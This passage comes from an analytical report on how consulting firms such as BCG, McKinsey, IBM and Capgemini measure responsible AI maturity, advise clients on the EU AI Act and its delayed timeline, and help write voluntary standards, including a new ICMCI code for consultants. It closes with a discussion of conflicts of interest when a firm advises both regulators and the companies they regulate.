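The framework is sensible, but Kleppe and colleagues don't report trying it at a company, and their industry examples are mostly hypothetical. Their main evidence of urgency is survey data and a count of incidents. In the survey, 10% of organisations had given AI decision-making powers, and respondents expected this to reach 35% within three years. They also cite a 21% rise in incidents from 2024 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. Stanford HAI gives final totals of 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of about 55%. BCG's figure may be lower because its paper came out before the year ended. Neither increase in incidents measures how risky AI is, because the number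 of systems in use and press coverage of them were also growing.

### IBM and Capgemini

IBM's published framework, which Boinodiris often presents in public, requires AI systems to be explainable, fair, robust, transparent and protective of privacy. It overlaps with ARTKIT's list but makes explainability a separate requirement, as most of the BCG panel would want. IBM has also released an open-source toolkit, AI Fairness 360, for measuring and reducing bias in models.

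Capgemini's research institute concentrates on surveys. *Rise of Agentic AI* (2025), based on a survey of 1,500 executives at large companies, reported that trust in fully autonomous agents had fallen from 43% to 27% in a year. Executives may have become more cautious after trying agents, which would be a healthy change. Capgemini treats trust as something companies need to build, and sells services to help them do so.

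### Measuring a gap they are paid to close

All these firms publish research showing that companies are behind on responsible AI, and they sell services that would help companies catch up. McKinsey's earlier survey counted paying for professional services as investment, so a client's consulting fees could count towards the spending that McKinsey associates with higher maturity. When BCG announced the 2023 results, Mills advised organisations to increase their commitment to responsible AI, "not pull back".

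Dotan and colleagues make a broader version of this objection, noting that private companies, especially big technology and consulting firms, created most of the existing maturity models for AI ethics. A company that designs such a model may define good governance in a way that suits its business or leaves out risks to the public. Many models also assume that every organisation develops in the same order, for instance by writing policies before putting them into practice. One start-up told the researchers it feared a low rating because it had not written down its good practices.

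Their alternative is a questionnaire based on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It has 60 statements about verifiable actions, such as regularly documenting bias problems, and a column for evidence. This would make inflated ratings harder to defend. Dotan also advises companies on AI ethics, so the questionnaire isn't entirely free of commercial interests.

The gap may still be real despite this objection. Dotan and colleagues cite research in which 76% of large companies had publicly signaled a commitment to AI ethics in 2022, for example by making a pledge or hiring a specialist, while only 9% reported documenting their data and models. They also use McKinsey's figures to argue that companies are lagging, so they evidently find some of the firm's research credible.

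Defenders of the consultancies can reply that these firms see many companies from the inside, including failures that a client would never show a professor. This is an advantage, but academics have some access too. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies that drew on interviews, workshops and other direct contact with practitioners. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, which has its own interest in the subject. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, surveyed 1,000 organisations in 20 industries, but their study was a collaboration between Stanford and Accenture, another consultancy.

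The bigger weakness in the reply is that the consultancies' surveys make little use of their inside view of clients. McKinsey and BCG send questionnaires to executives, which a university could also do. Only they could publish anonymised evidence from their client work, such as how many systems failed testing, what went wrong, and whether failures became rarer after the client adopted the framework. BCG's client cases come closest, but they contain no measurements.

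## Their advice on regulation and their part in setting standards

Consultancies help clients comply with AI law, advise the governments that make it, and help write voluntary standards. Compliance work is the easiest to examine because the firms advertise it.

### What a consultancy tells a client about the AI Act

Suppose the bank from the loan example also wants software that ranks job applicants. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lists selecting applicants as a high-risk use, so the bank may use the software only if it meets extra requirements. Capgemini's *EU AI Act compliance infographic* (2024) is a flowchart that guides clients through these requirements. The bank first makes an inventory of its AI systems and puts each one in a risk category. It then works out its legal role, because a provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, has more duties than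 a deployer, which uses one.

As a deployer, the bank has to build its staff's understanding of AI, have people oversee the software, and help monitor it and report problems. In some cases it must also assess the software's effects on fundamental rights. The vendor, as provider, needs a risk management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and an entry in an EU database, among other things.

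Capgemini tells clients to determine their role under the Act case by case, which matters most when a consultancy builds the software. The Act also treats a company as a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that commissioned its ranking software from a consultancy could therefore have the provider's longer list of duties, and should settle which role it has before signing the contract.

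The flowchart gives August 2026 as the deadline for these duties. That was correct in September 2024, but the EU changed the law in July 2026 through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now has these main dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first prohibitions, and the duty to promote AI literacy |
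| August 2025 | Rules for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in effect |
| December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring |
| August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

The delay also covers AI for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

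A consultant could also point the bank to a way around the hiring rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the EU market before December 2, 2027 has to meet them only if someone substantially modifies it after that date (systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless). The bank could avoid most of the new duties by buying early and changing little. This advice would be legally accurate but would leave job applicants less protected. A firm that sells responsible AI as well as compliance should recommend human oversight and bias tests anyway. The amendment doesn't require such tests, but it makes them easier by letting more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias when other data would not be enough.

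Nobody can yet tell the bank exactly what compliance will require, so a consultant who promises a fully compliant hiring system today is partly guessing. Once the EU publishes its official technical standards, a provider that follows them will be presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act, according to the Data Protection Report (2026). The European Commission calls these standards voluntary "but decisive for legal certainty", and the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 target for writing them. In May 2026 the Commission published guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but only as a non-binding draft, Inside Privacy reported.

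Capgemini's sales page for this service, *EU AI Act compliance*, describes a software platform that maps a client's AI systems, assesses their risks, plans corrections and keeps the documentation. It also includes technical tests and staff training. This would save the bank a lot of work, but Capgemini states on the flowchart that it does not offer legal consultation, so the bank still needs a lawyer to confirm how the Act classifies its software.

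Capgemini also opens the flowchart by warning of fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover. Under the Act, that maximum applies only to prohibited practices, such as social scoring. The limit for breaches of the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3%.

### Does early compliance pay?

BCG gives similar advice in an article on AI rules around the world, apparently from 2025. It contrasts the EU's binding rules and China's strict controls on generative AI with the more flexible approaches of the United States, Britain and the Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN. It advises companies to match their systems to each region's categories, document them from the start, test them with simulated attacks, set up internal oversight and adjust to each market. The tools it recommends include ARTKIT, its own testing toolkit.

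The article presents early compliance as "a strategic advantage", but its evidence is weak. BCG says OpenAI entered the European market quickly because it aligned GPT-5 early with EU transparency rules, but does not compare it with a rival that complied late. The other example is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that received heavy fines in Europe under privacy law, so its case shows little about the AI Act.

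The postponement also weakens the argument. A company that put off preparing for the high-risk rules gained 16 months, while one that followed the consultancies' advice paid earlier than it had to. The company that prepared early may still have come out ahead, since an inventory and bias tests are useful whatever the deadline. But that is a reason to do the work as good management, even without the threat of fines.

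McKinsey's 2026 survey found that organisations saw some regulatory frameworks as less influential than before. The firm suggests that companies now adopt responsible AI more for its business value than for compliance. But the European Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk rules just before the survey, so managers may simply have stopped worrying about a law that had become less urgent. Their interest could return as December 2027 approaches.

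### Who should answer for general-purpose AI

The bank's hiring software may run on a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If the model is biased, the bank could be penalised for a fault it can't see or fix. In 2025, BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review asked their expert panel whether producers of such models can be held accountable for how they develop them. *How to Hold General-Purpose AI Producers Accountable* reports that 73% agreed.

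It was easier to agree on the principle than on how to apply it. Philip Dawson of Armilla AI said that binding rules mostly target the companies that build or use applications, even when the underlying model caused the failure. Ben Dias of the airline group IAG said it is hard to tell whether a fault came from the producer or from how someone used the model. Amit Shah of Instalily compared producers to car makers, who are not to blame for every reckless driver. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank answered that car makers still have to meet safety standards.

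Stefaan Verhulst of GovLab made the most workable proposal, to divide accountability according to what each party controls. A producer would be responsible for the model's security and technical safeguards. The bank using the hiring software would presumably be responsible for how recruiters use the rankings. This would not solve Dias's problem, because someone still has to trace the fault, and the bank would need information that only the producer has.

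The article recommends binding regulation, independent watchdogs with technical expertise, and more involvement by ordinary businesses in making the rules. Few such businesses had joined the working groups behind the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so model developers risked being overrepresented. This is a fair concern, but most of BCG's clients use other companies' models and would benefit from rules that moved responsibility towards the producers.

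### Boinodiris in North Carolina, and Mills's government clients

Phaedra Boinodiris of IBM Consulting sits on the North Carolina AI Leadership Council, which Governor Josh Stein created in September 2025 to advise the state on AI strategy, policy and training. The governor appoints all 27 members for two-year terms (North Carolina Governor's Office, *North Carolina AI Leadership Council*). The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2025) lists Boinodiris alongside legislators, state officials and executives from companies such as SAS.

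The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's main product so far is its *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap*, a plan with 25 recommendations. State agencies would have to meet minimum standards before deploying AI, and no AI system could make the final decision on someone's benefits. Each cabinet agency would appoint an AI liaison, who would spend at least half their time on oversight and have enough authority to enforce the standards. The roadmap is more specific about the liaisons' authority than anything BCG or McKinsey has published about its own reviewers.

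The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that Boinodiris, a council member, voted for the plan in June 2026. It passed by 16 votes to 1, with Hannah Drummond, a vice president of the state's labour federation, opposed. The minutes do not give Drummond's reasons. At an April meeting that Boinodiris also attended, members stressed that the liaisons would need real authority, but the council's April *Meeting Minutes* (2026) do not record who made the point. Boinodiris's influence on the plan is not documented.

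None of BCG's staff sit on the council, but the influence of its published research on the same plan is easier to trace. The roadmap warns that AI will transform about half of US jobs by 2029, and links to a BCG study.

Steven Mills's advice to governments is harder to trace. He leads BCG's Center for Digital Government, but BCG does not publish what he recommends to its public-sector clients, and no testimony or consultation response appears to set it out. In a 2023 BCG interview about AI regulation, he and his colleague Kirsten Rulf discussed what new laws would mean for companies. Some confidentiality is normal in consulting, but it leaves citizens unable to tell whether his advice was good or whether their government followed it.

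### Voluntary standards and the consultants' code

Consultancies also help write guidance through international groups. The World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance brings together companies, governments and researchers. The Forum's 2025 paper with Capgemini, *AI Agents in Action*, recommends stricter oversight for agents with more autonomy and authority. IBM was a founding premier member of Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up in 2023 to develop open-source tools for testing AI. Both groups' guidance is voluntary, but regulators and large buyers often borrow from such guidance when they write their own requirements, so the firms that help draft it can gain influence early.

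Consultants now also have a voluntary standard for their own work. In May 2026 the International Council of Management Consulting Institutes (ICMCI), a global association of national professional bodies, adopted a code on AI. Consultancy.uk's *ICMCI launches Code for the responsible use of AI in management consulting* (2026) presented the launch in the context of several scandals in which firms, which it did not name, gave clients "hallucinated" work containing material made up by an AI system. The best-known case is probably Deloitte's in Australia. In October 2025 the firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that included invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

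ICMCI's *Code of Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence for the Management Consulting Profession* (2026) addresses such failures by requiring consultants to check facts, calculations and citations themselves. They remain as responsible for AI-assisted work as for anything they wrote unaided. They must also tell clients when AI materially shapes the advice, and keep confidential data out of tools that might reuse it unless contracts and technical safeguards prevent reuse.

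The second part of the code, on advising clients about AI, is more demanding. Consultants should:

- present the option of not adopting AI at all
- avoid overstating their own expertise
- seek the views of the people a system will affect most
- advise against systems where human oversight exists only on paper
- keep a record when a client goes ahead against their advice

A consultant should tell the client to drop a project if its ethical risks can't be dealt with adequately, even if this costs the consultant's firm money. In the hiring example, a consultant who found that recruiters had only seconds to check each ranking would have to object, however keen the bank was.

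The code's principles are mandatory for people who hold ICMCI's Certified Management Consultant designation. The code also applies to firms that operate under a member institute's standards or choose to adopt it, but it mostly "expects" or "encourages" them to align their policies. Neither ICMCI nor Consultancy.uk names BCG, McKinsey, IBM or Capgemini as an adopter, so the code probably doesn't bind uncertified consultants at these firms.

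Sanctions range from a warning to loss of the designation, and a national institute can refer serious cases to the authorities. But consultants, unlike doctors, generally don't need a licence to practise, so someone who lost the designation could keep working. A large client could do more to enforce the code by writing its requirements into contracts.

### Advising both sides

Capgemini calls itself a trusted adviser to the European Commission "for over 30 years" on the page where it sells help with the AI Act. It does not say that it advised the Commission on the Act, but a firm that works for both a regulator and the companies being regulated has a possible conflict of interest. It could favour complicated rules because they create compliance work, or recommend weakening a rule that would hurt a large client. It could also use what it learns from working for the regulator to help private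 clients. Any of this could happen without bad faith, because advisers can easily come to see a problem the way their biggest clients do.

Governments have reason to accept some of this risk because officials need to know how companies use AI. A law written without that knowledge could impose heavy paperwork without addressing the real dangers. Excluding everyone with commercial ties would exclude many people who have built or tested these systems.

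Capgemini promotes its work for the Commission and its regulatory knowledge to clients. McKinsey has had to answer the criticism directly, in a case unrelated to AI. In *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), a US House committee reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the Food and Drug Administration and opioid makers, some of them at the same time. McKinsey replied that its work for the agency concerned organisation and operations, not decisions about particular drugs. The distinction is reasonable, but how an agency organises its inspections can affect every company it inspects.

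A government hiring a firm to advise it on AI could require the firm to disclose which affected companies it serves, and to keep the same consultants from working for both the government and those companies. ICMCI's AI code has no specific rule on advising both regulators and the companies they regulate, and relies on the profession's general duty of objectivity.
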